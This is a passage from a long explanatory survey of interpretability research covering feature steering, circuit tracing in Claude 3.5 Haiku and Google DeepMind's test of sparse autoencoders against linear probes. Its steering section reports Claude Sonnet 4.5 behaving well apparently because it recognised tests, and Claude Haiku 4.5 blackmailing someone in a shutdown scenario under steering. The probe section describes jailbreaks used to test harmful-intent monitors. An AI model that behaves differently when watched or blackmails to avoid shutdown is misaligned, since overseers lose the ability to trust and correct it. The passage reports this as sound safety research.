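A knob also needs to have the effect its label describes. Researchers label features by the text that activates them, which is evidence about how the model processes its input, and then use those features to change its output. A feature that responds to something in the input often doesn't have the matching effect on the output.

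*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) describes two features that are active when a Claude model answers "What is the color of grass?" Both seem to represent green, since the same kinds of passages activate them and both directly raise the scores of words for green. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second has no effect on the answer. The second feeds into later features for colour codes, the six-character strings that web designers use. When the question asks for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue. The second feature therefore does steer the model, but only on a task that its label would not have suggested.

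The team then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored where it placed the right one, from 0 for first to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. With only the passages that activated each feature, the usual basis for a label, the score was 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.446, and adding a list of the later features each one connects to brought it to 0.355. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting. Ten groups chosen for being confusing can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a reasonable label can give almost no indication of which feature will steer the model.

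Other researchers have found the same gap on Google's open Gemma 2 models. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, gave each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the text that activates a feature matches the words it promotes, and the output score measures how well those words match the feature's effect on what the model writes. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while features with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. This means that good features for steering can be identified in advance, but by their output scores rather than their labels.

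The effect of adjusting a feature may not carry over to new prompts, for a similar reason. Templeton and colleagues got Claude 3 Sonnet to rewrite a faulty function correctly by suppressing the code-error feature, but only after they ended the prompt with the characters that mark a new line of input. They describe the behaviour as sensitive to such details, which the picture of a panel of knobs leaves out.

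### Side effects and the useful range

The last condition is that a knob changes only its target. Five months after the public demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet. The May study had relied on individual examples in which the researchers "artificially dialed up and down various features", in the October paper's words. This time they ran the same tests on 29 features related to social bias and political views, and called the results mixed.

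They tested general ability with one set of questions on broad knowledge and another on medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about nine characteristics such as age and disability, and with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. They varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and sampled ten answers to each question.

Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to general ability. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply, sometimes so far that the model became unusable. The researchers called the range a sweet spot and were surprised that it was the same for all 29 features. If the units are the same as in the May study, whose method they followed, the tenfold setting that made the model describe itself as a bridge was well outside this range.

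Within the range, some features had the intended effect. Raising a feature for considering multiple perspectives to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50% across the range, and one for left-wing ideology reduced the choice of such answers by 47%.

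Other results would have been hard to guess from the labels:

- A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10%. The researchers suggest that it may have made the model dwell on gender.
- The same feature increased age bias by 13%, even though discussions of age don't necessarily activate it.
- The anti-abortion feature raised the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature that was actually about immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

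These side effects all appeared inside the sweet spot, where tests of general ability had found little wrong. A developer who tested only the steered model's factual knowledge would have missed them.

Overlap between directions may account for some of this, and strong steering increases its effect. Suppose two unrelated features each reach a maximum of 6, and their directions have a dot product of 0.03, roughly the overlap that the formula in the first section gave for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. Clamping the first feature at ten times its maximum when it is inactive adds 60 along its direction, which adds 1.8 to the measured value of the second. That is 30% of the second feature's maximum, on text unrelated to it, and thousands of other features may change by similar amounts. Correlations in the training text probably matter too. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration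 often appear together there, and a model that has learned the connection will reproduce it.

The same pattern has appeared in another model and on a non-political topic. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an attempt to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. Steering also made it refuse more harmless requests, and its scores on factual recall and reasoning fell. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

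### Asking the model instead

Someone who wants a model to talk about bridges can also ask it to in a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. The comparison covered 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the automatic labels of existing SAE features, so in principle each had a matching feature to steer with.

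For every concept, they gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions. Another language model graded each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any grade makes the score zero. A fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a question about tax would score zero, although it would have counted as a success in Anthropic's demonstration. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths per concept, used half of the instructions to choose the best one, and reported results on the other half.

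| Method | What it does | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds a written request to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | Retrains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one steering direction from labelled examples | 0.543 |
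| Difference in means | Adds the difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | Adds the direction of the matching feature | 0.165 |

Prompting beat SAE steering in 94.5% of concept-by-concept comparisons, and its lead was larger on the bigger model. Even subtracting one average from another, which takes a set of examples and almost no computing, did better than an SAE. Stronger steering made the models worse at following instructions, whichever method was used.

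Poor labels are part of the explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Automatic labelling tends to produce descriptions of particular words and to miss broader ideas. They tried to correct for this by choosing, for each concept, the feature that was best at detecting it in labelled examples. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection is 1, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The steering score went down slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. So even a feature that was good at recognising a concept was no better at producing it. (Google DeepMind's comparison of SAEs with probes for detection comes in a later section.)

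Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs. They labelled features differently, by matching them to the tags on posts in Stack Exchange forums about subjects such as cooking, law and sport, and kept the best 50 matches that passed their filters. On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark.

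The comparison slightly favors the features. The LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts, and prompting also did better on the new labels, probably because words like "baseball" are easier to work into a response than the old descriptions. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at the grade for including the concept, the gap between steering and prompting nearly closed, so good labels do make a difference. Prompting still scored higher overall. The two researchers set out to defend SAEs, but they describe steering as "controlled" damage to the model and consider it less useful in products for that reason.

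Anthropic also found, in a small follow-up to the bias study, that written prompts affected the model's answers to the abortion and immigration questions about as much as features did, with similar side effects. SAEs had done better in the May study, where Templeton and colleagues compared them with directions computed from just one or two examples. In seven cases where a feature steered well, the direction worked equally well in two and failed in five. AxBench provided 144 examples per concept, which may be why the simple method caught up. Templeton and colleagues had expected something like this, and thought features would be mainly useful for revealing concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

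### Steering as an experiment

Steering can still be useful despite these limits, because a researcher testing one hypothesis doesn't need a complete panel, or a knob good enough for a product. One knob that has a large enough effect on the right thing may be enough, and sometimes it lets the researcher answer a question that prompting can't.

One such question came up before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Safety tests often put a model in an invented situation and watch what it does. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that Anthropic found Sonnet 4.5 had become increasingly aware of being tested late in its training, and that SAE features related to evaluations had become active more often. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0%. The model could have been well behaved in general, or it could have behaved well because it recognised the tests.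 Telling it that the situation was real would not have shown which explanation was right, since it might not have believed the claim.

The researchers instead suppressed the model's internal signs of suspicion by steering along the evaluation features and along directions derived from pairs of statements, such as "The following is a fiction scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fiction". The model then said much less often that it seemed to be in a test. In some cases it also behaved worse, and its rate of misaligned behaviour was roughly 8% when they subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that even then, the model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

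This is probably the most useful thing anyone has done with the technique, because it let the researchers find out that a score of 0% would have been misleading. But the 8% is not a reliable measure of how often the model would behave badly in real use. Steering removed only part of the model's suspicion, which would make the figure too low. It may also have disturbed other things, as it did in the bias study, which would make the figure too high. Comparing the result with random steering of the same strength helps separate these effects, but doesn't show what an unsuspecting Sonnet 4.5 would have done.

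In April 2026, an Anthropic study also found that steering features for emotion concepts changed how the model behaved. The note by Goel and colleagues a month later gives an example with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In the test, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the set-up as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers turned up several features related to desperation, one at a time, and found that one led the model to blackmail the person while the others had no effect.

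The feature that worked connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the rest connected to features about discussing it. The note gives no frequency for the blackmail, so the example shows that the effect exists but not how strong it is. The example also doesn't show that the model feels desperate. The result is useful to an auditor mainly because it narrows down which of several similar features to monitor. Someone who had tried only one of the others would have concluded that desperation makes no difference.

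### What steering leaves unexplained

All these experiments support the second claim on the scale from the first section, causal influence, but not the third, a chain of components. Causing a behavior by intervening in a model doesn't reveal how the model would produce that behavior on its own.

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for functions that add numbers. When they clamped it to five times its maximum while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model described the function as returning the sum of its inputs and gave the answer as 3. Later layers evidently respond to the feature as they would to code that adds. But the experiment does not identify the components that recognise addition in a program, or the ones that work out that 1 plus 2 is 3. Many different circuits before and after the feature could produce the same result.

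Steering can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so researchers who want to know whether a feature matters in ordinary use have to remove it while it is active at its natural strength. Templeton and colleagues did this for every active feature on a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone and the model has to say how he feels. The two features that contributed most to the answer "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Across this prompt and another, the most active features were mostly not the ones whose removal mattered most, and the correlation between how active a feature was and how much its removal mattered was only 0.12.

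Even that experiment identifies important features but doesn't show how one leads to another. The sadness feature might depend on the one for wanting to be alone, or both might depend on something earlier that the SAE missed. Path patching could answer this kind of question in the name task. After seeing unexpected effects in its bias study, Anthropic similarly suggested that steering a model well may require understanding how features work together in circuits.

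## Tracing the steps of a computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, five months after its bias study, Anthropic published a way to link features into circuits and draw the result as a diagram. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. When the method works, a trained researcher can see the outline of a mechanism within an hour or two, even in a model far larger than GPT-2 small. But the researcher is looking at a substitute for the model, and it is hard to be sure that the two work the same way.

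### From features to a replacement model

In one of the simpler examples, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to look at the steps inside the model to tell which happened.

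A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the MLPs transform them, so it isn't well suited to tracing a computation. A transcoder is a similar network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Researchers use these features in place of the MLP's neurons, which lets them calculate how strongly one feature contributes to another.

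Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The strength of feature i in layer k is

a_i = JumpReLU(e_i · x_k),

where x_k is the residual stream at that layer, e_i is the direction the feature responds to, and JumpReLU turns any value below a threshold into zero. The estimated output of the MLP in layer m is

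ŷ_m = sum of a_i d_(i→m) over all features i in layers 1 to m,

where d_(i→m) is the vector that feature i writes to layer m. Training minimises the squared error of these estimates, added up over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

Features write to many layers because language models often amplify the same information in one layer after another, and separate transcoders for each layer would need a new feature each time. Given the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", separate transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced this path with features in the first layer.

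For Haiku, the team trained a transcoder with 30 million features on about 16 billion tokens. An average of 235 features were active per token. The team also trained a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model. The replacement model uses the transcoder's estimates in place of every MLP and leaves attention unchanged.

In a test on the research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy cases. Barez and colleagues warn against generalising from this figure, since there has been little testing on larger models or unusual inputs. The figure applies only to the research model. Haiku's transcoder was less accurate, with an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, against 11.5% for the research model.

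### Forcing a match on one prompt

Because small errors build up from layer to layer, the team made a corrected version of the replacement model for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate at every layer and token. If the real output is (4, 1) and the estimate is (3, 1.5), the error term is (1, −0.5), and adding it to the estimate restores the real output. They also froze the attention patterns, which are how much each head draws on each earlier token, and the rescaling factors between layers.

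The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder misses. The outputs would match even with a useless transcoder, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is good.

The benefit is that only multiplication and addition remain between one feature and the next. The strength of a connection is the source feature's activation times a fixed weight. If a Texas feature has an activation of 2, and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 1.5, it contributes 3 to that feature. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 2 and the error terms contribute 0.5, the total is 5.5. The "Austin" feature becomes active if this total exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error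 terms and the most likely next tokens.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths, keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then thins out the connections. This removes about nine nodes in ten, though hundreds can remain. Researchers label the remaining features and merge those that play the same role into groups called supernodes. In a prompt about acronyms, for example, they merged three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's initial D mattered. They grouped the features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough, and they admit that the grouping is partly subjective.

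The last step is to test the graph's predictions in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made Haiku name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". So Haiku seems to use the state as an intermediate step. The graph had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that a memorised shortcut contributes as well.

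### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for Haiku adding 36 and 59 had two main paths, which ran in parallel. Most people learn to do this sum in sequence, by adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a feature for sums near 92. The other path computed only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 fed a "6 + 9" feature, which fed features for sums ending in 5. Later features combined the two results into 95. The two results can determine the answer together, though neither is enough alone. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for instance, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

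Ameisen and colleagues call the "6 + 9" feature a lookup table feature, because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. There is a mathematical reason why the network needs some intermediate step of this kind. Before applying its threshold, a feature adds a quantity that depends on the first number to one that depends on the second, u(a) + v(b). Suppose a single feature had to detect every pair that adds up to 5. It would need to be above its threshold for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

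[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)],

so if both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be as well. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong.

Addition also allows an unusually thorough check on the labels, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and the researchers could plot how a feature responds to all of them. The plots showed that they had mislabelled many features when they relied on examples from ordinary text. For example, they had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. Researchers can't plot every possible case of refusal or deception, and the labels there are probably worse.

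The interventions mostly supported the two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact but Haiku answered 98, as expected if the last digit now came from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The explanation predicts which part of the answer will change, but not always the new value.

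Lindsey and colleagues also found the "6 + 9" feature active in text that contains no explicit sums. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year, 1995. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with one for "9 + 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature has a general function and isn't specific to one prompt.

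When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. Part of this account is close, since a feature for 6 + 9 did play a role, but it describes the textbook method and leaves out the estimate of the size. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to add by whatever internal method gave the right answers. A model's after-the-fact explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

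### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In the study's best-known example, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only at the final word, where separate paths for sound and meaning would meet.

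Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break produced a different line, ending in "habit". Adding a "green" feature instead produced a line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The same intervention had no effect at any other token. The planned word also influenced the words before it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

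The team repeated the test on 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting either "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the new second line was "who tried to be helpful and green".

These results are much stronger evidence of planning than a probe that could read "rabbit" from the activations early, because they show that later words depend on the feature. However, the 70% measures how often Haiku ended the line with an injected word, not how often it picks a rhyme in advance. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Haiku may not have planned the ending.

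### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The work is also slow. A researcher can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, but testing it can take longer. At an hour and a half each, one person would need about nine months of full-time work to study 1,000 graphs, and about 750 of those would give no satisfying insight.

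The method's most serious omission is attention. It freezes the attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved between two words but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows only that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. A hand-traced induction circuit explains more, and the researchers concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

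The problem also affects less trivial questions. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct. The analysis of the name circuit in GPT-2 small has the opposite gap. It explains where the heads attend but almost nothing about the MLPs.

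Error terms also limit tracing, because they have no inputs in the graph and nobody can interpret them. Haiku refused a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Such unusual inputs are often the ones that matter for safety, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

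A graph also shows only active features, although a feature that stays off can be just as important. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default, but familiar names suppress them. Because these features are off when Haiku is asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the researchers had to compare that question with one about an invented Michael Batkin to find the mechanism.

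### The problem with studying a stand-in

Even a transcoder with no errors could be misleading, because two systems can produce the same activations through different steps. In a toy model, the first MLP might turn "Dallas" into "Texas" and the second turn "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful transcoder would have one active feature for each step. But a cross-layer transcoder could also use a single Dallas feature that writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "Austin" to the second's. Both versions would reproduce every activation on prompts about Dallas.

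Training may even favour the wrong one. The sparsity penalty for each feature is proportional to

tanh(c × strength × length of its combined output vectors),

where c is a constant. If c, the strength and the length of each output vector are all 1, the faithful version has a penalty of 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. The shortcut's penalty is tanh(√2), or about 0.89. The two versions behave differently only when somebody intervenes. After a swap of Texas for California, the faithful version would say "Sacramento" and the shortcut would still say "Austin". Haiku itself said "Sacramento", which is why that experiment is more convincing than any measure of how well the transcoder matches the activations.

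The shortcut lacks what Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness, which they also tried to measure more broadly. They disturbed the research model and its local replacement in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably with each further layer. Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful by this measure, so making them bigger may not solve the problem.

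Other results were more encouraging. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The case studies also mostly passed their tests, but those tests were coarse. The researchers changed whole groups of features, often had to push them to negative values because setting them to zero did too little, and typically reported the range of layers with the largest effect. When attention is frozen, an effect on a directly connected feature is also almost guaranteed, so only the effects further along really test the graph.

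The sum of 36 and 59 shows how hard it can be to tell a mechanism from an artefact of the method. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found evidence that other language models represent numbers along a helix, a spring-shaped curve, and add them with trigonometric operations. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graphs contain many separate lookup features but no helix. A joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, suggests that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so they may break a smooth curve into many small pieces.

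In both accounts, the model combines an approximate size with an exact remainder. The accounts differ on whether it contains something like an addition table, and the graphs can't show which is right.

The joint report also describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph shows how a model added two particular numbers, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could also interpret connections that hold across prompts. For instance, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. Elsewhere they mostly found these general connections hard to interpret, partly because many link features that are never active together. On the scale from the first section, the best case studies support the third claim, that a chain of components explains a behaviour on the inputs tested, often only one.

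### Repeating the work on open models

Outsiders can't inspect Haiku, so independent checks have to use other models. Anthropic released its tools publicly in May 2025, and its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, said that the graphs "(partially) reveal the steps" behind an output. People have since made more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia, and researchers have used the method on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. According to the joint report, these replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were uninterpretable and some pieces were missing. The mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's, as one might expect from smaller models.

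The most informative replication used a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found neurons in the model that together promote later years and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features to see whether it would reveal the same mechanism. The transcoder's predictions had a token accuracy of 59%.

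The transcoder found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but the resulting explanation was less tidy. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another affected the prediction only when the starting year was exactly 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another feature favoured even numbers after odd ones and was also active between the words in pairs such as "pros and cons".

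Goodfire doesn't know why its results differ from the earlier ones. It chose its features from a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined many, which may explain some of the messiness. But the narrow features also resemble the lookup features in the addition graphs, so this could be another case of a transcoder breaking a general mechanism into special cases. The replication confirms that the method finds useful leads, but it gives less reason to trust the details of a graph when there is no earlier study to compare it with.

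Cost is the other obstacle. Because each feature needs a separate output vector for every later layer, the size of a cross-layer transcoder grows with roughly the square of the number of layers. Barez and colleagues give the number of parameters as

N = (e d² / 2)(L² + 3L),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual stream vector and e is the number of features per layer divided by d. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and vectors of length 768, and Goodfire used e = 64. That makes about 3.4 billion parameters, nearly 30 times as many as the model it was meant to explain.

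Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters would take about 210 hours on an H100, a processor used for AI. A transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version, with more features and more training text, would take an estimated 3,844 hours. A large company can easily afford this, but many academic groups can't. Saving the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for a billion tokens also takes more than 130 terabytes of storage, although there are ways to avoid keeping them all. Separate transcoders for each layer need less computation, and the joint report found that they performed worse, but not dramatically.

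Barez and colleagues name only three applications of cross-layer transcoders beyond the original studies: Goodfire's replication, the joint report and a study of how models represent several languages. They think the likely reason is that the transcoders are difficult to train and use.

Researchers have also tried to fix particular weaknesses. One group retrained a language model so that each attention head draws on only a few tokens. The model performed nearly as well as before, and its attribution graphs became simpler. Another approach replaces transcoder features with operations such as "add 3" or a rotation, which might describe arithmetic better than a long list of special cases. Neither approach has yet produced a set of findings comparable to the Haiku study's.

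### A microscope, or a model of the specimen

Anthropic announced the research to the public in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which called the method "a kind of AI microscope" and the findings "AI biology". The press repeated the microscope comparison. Waters (2025), in *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*, wrote of a rare glimpse into a model's hidden reasoning. IBM made a stronger claim in its title, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*.

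The microscope comparison is misleading because a microscope forms an image from the specimen itself, while an attribution graph is a diagram of a second network that imitates the original model and needs corrections to match it on a single prompt. Tests on the original model partly make up for this, but they check only a few of the connections in each graph. Lindsey and colleagues also use the comparison, but they immediately follow it with the one-in-four success rate. They also warn against taking the analogy between features and cells too literally, because the definition of a feature, unlike that of a cell, is still unclear.

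"Biology" is a better description because nobody designed the mechanisms inside Haiku, so researchers have to discover them by observation and experiment, one case at a time. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples existence proofs, meaning that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts, and the evidence supports that. The joint report argues that the field can now move "from microscopes to biology" because existing tools can answer many important questions. That claim is optimistic, given the method's few applications.

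Anthropic was fairly open about the limits in its public summary, saying that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, that some of what it shows may be an artefact, and that analysing a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of work. But it left out the one-in-four figure and made some findings sound more general than they were. It said that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", whereas the paper reported features for planned words in about half of the poems. It also referred to tracing "Claude's actual internal reasoning", which overstates what a partial graph of a stand-in model shows.

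The difference matters most for safety. The summary presented the method as a proof of concept for catching worrying reasoning. In the paper, Lindsey and colleagues agree that researchers may "get lucky" and catch a problem this way, but see a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the computation that matters. They would count a search with these tools that found nothing wrong as only very modest evidence that a model is safe. They expected to replace the method with significantly different ones. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team moved its focus away from fully explaining neural networks, as a later section describes.

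## Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders and its change of strategy

In March 2025, the same month Anthropic published its circuit tracing papers, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would put less work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it had spent much of the previous year trying to improve. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a long post of results they thought unsuited to a paper. Their main finding was that a very simple classifier was better than SAE features at detecting whether a user wanted help with something harmful.

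### Detecting harmful intent

The team wanted a task that it could score objectively, that other people cared about, and on which SAEs should have an advantage. It chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to a chatbot. A prompt counted as harmful if the user asked for help doing harm, whether or not the model refused.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of such requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to harmful prompts, using wording designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by asking it to play a character. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count the words in the text. This gave them 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for an in-distribution test, which uses new prompts of the same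 kinds.

The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 prompts from other sources, including some that look toxic but aren't. It used two jailbreaks that were not in the training data and two new harmless requests, to repeat the text in capitals and to list synonyms. This is closer to what a real monitor would face, since attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks. It also exposes classifiers that have learned an accidental difference between the training sources. The researchers had found one such difference when a feature that seemed to respond to question marks separated the two sets very well, because only Alpaca contained questions. They removed the differences they found before the final comparison.

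All the classifiers took as input the residual stream activations at layer 20 of a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The baseline was a linear probe, which learns a single direction and scores each prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. The SAE classifiers used either the single best feature or a group of 2 to 50 features. The team expected the SAE classifiers to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts is less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

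The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training data and the in-distribution test, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. About 20 features together did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

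Part of the reason seems to be that the SAE discards information that a probe needs mainly for unfamiliar prompts. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector instead of the vector itself. This lowered the score by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048, to about 0.95, on unfamiliar ones. At 0.95, the probe would put one harmful-harmless pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe trained on the original vectors.

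That can't be the whole explanation, and Smith and colleagues list several others. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, or the SAE may have failed to learn some of those concepts. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as well as it represents real ones, so a short list of features would not protect against them. Their data do not distinguish between these possibilities.

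The linear probe's near-perfect score should also be read with some caution. The researchers had used SAE features to clean the data, and without that cleaning the probe would presumably have learned to rely on question marks too. The jailbreaks were designed to fool chatbots, not probes, so the score doesn't measure how the probe would perform against someone trying to evade it. A probe also supports only the first claim on the scale from the first section, that a property can be read from the activations.

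Other comparisons mostly gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, including when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. On average, SAE features did worse than ordinary classifiers in every setting. Anthropic researchers, however, found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting misuse related to biology when they took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues got little benefit from the same method.

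### Why a plausible label is weaker evidence

Much of the earlier evidence for SAEs consisted of features for which the examples that activated them most strongly had something obvious in common. Researchers labelled these features after looking at the examples, and the labels were hard to prove wrong because there is no list of the model's true features to check them against. In the harmful-intent test, the right answers were fixed in advance, so the team could test its prediction, which turned out to be wrong. The comparison with a linear probe mattered just as much, because without it an SAE classifier that scored 0.95 on new jailbreaks would have looked impressive.

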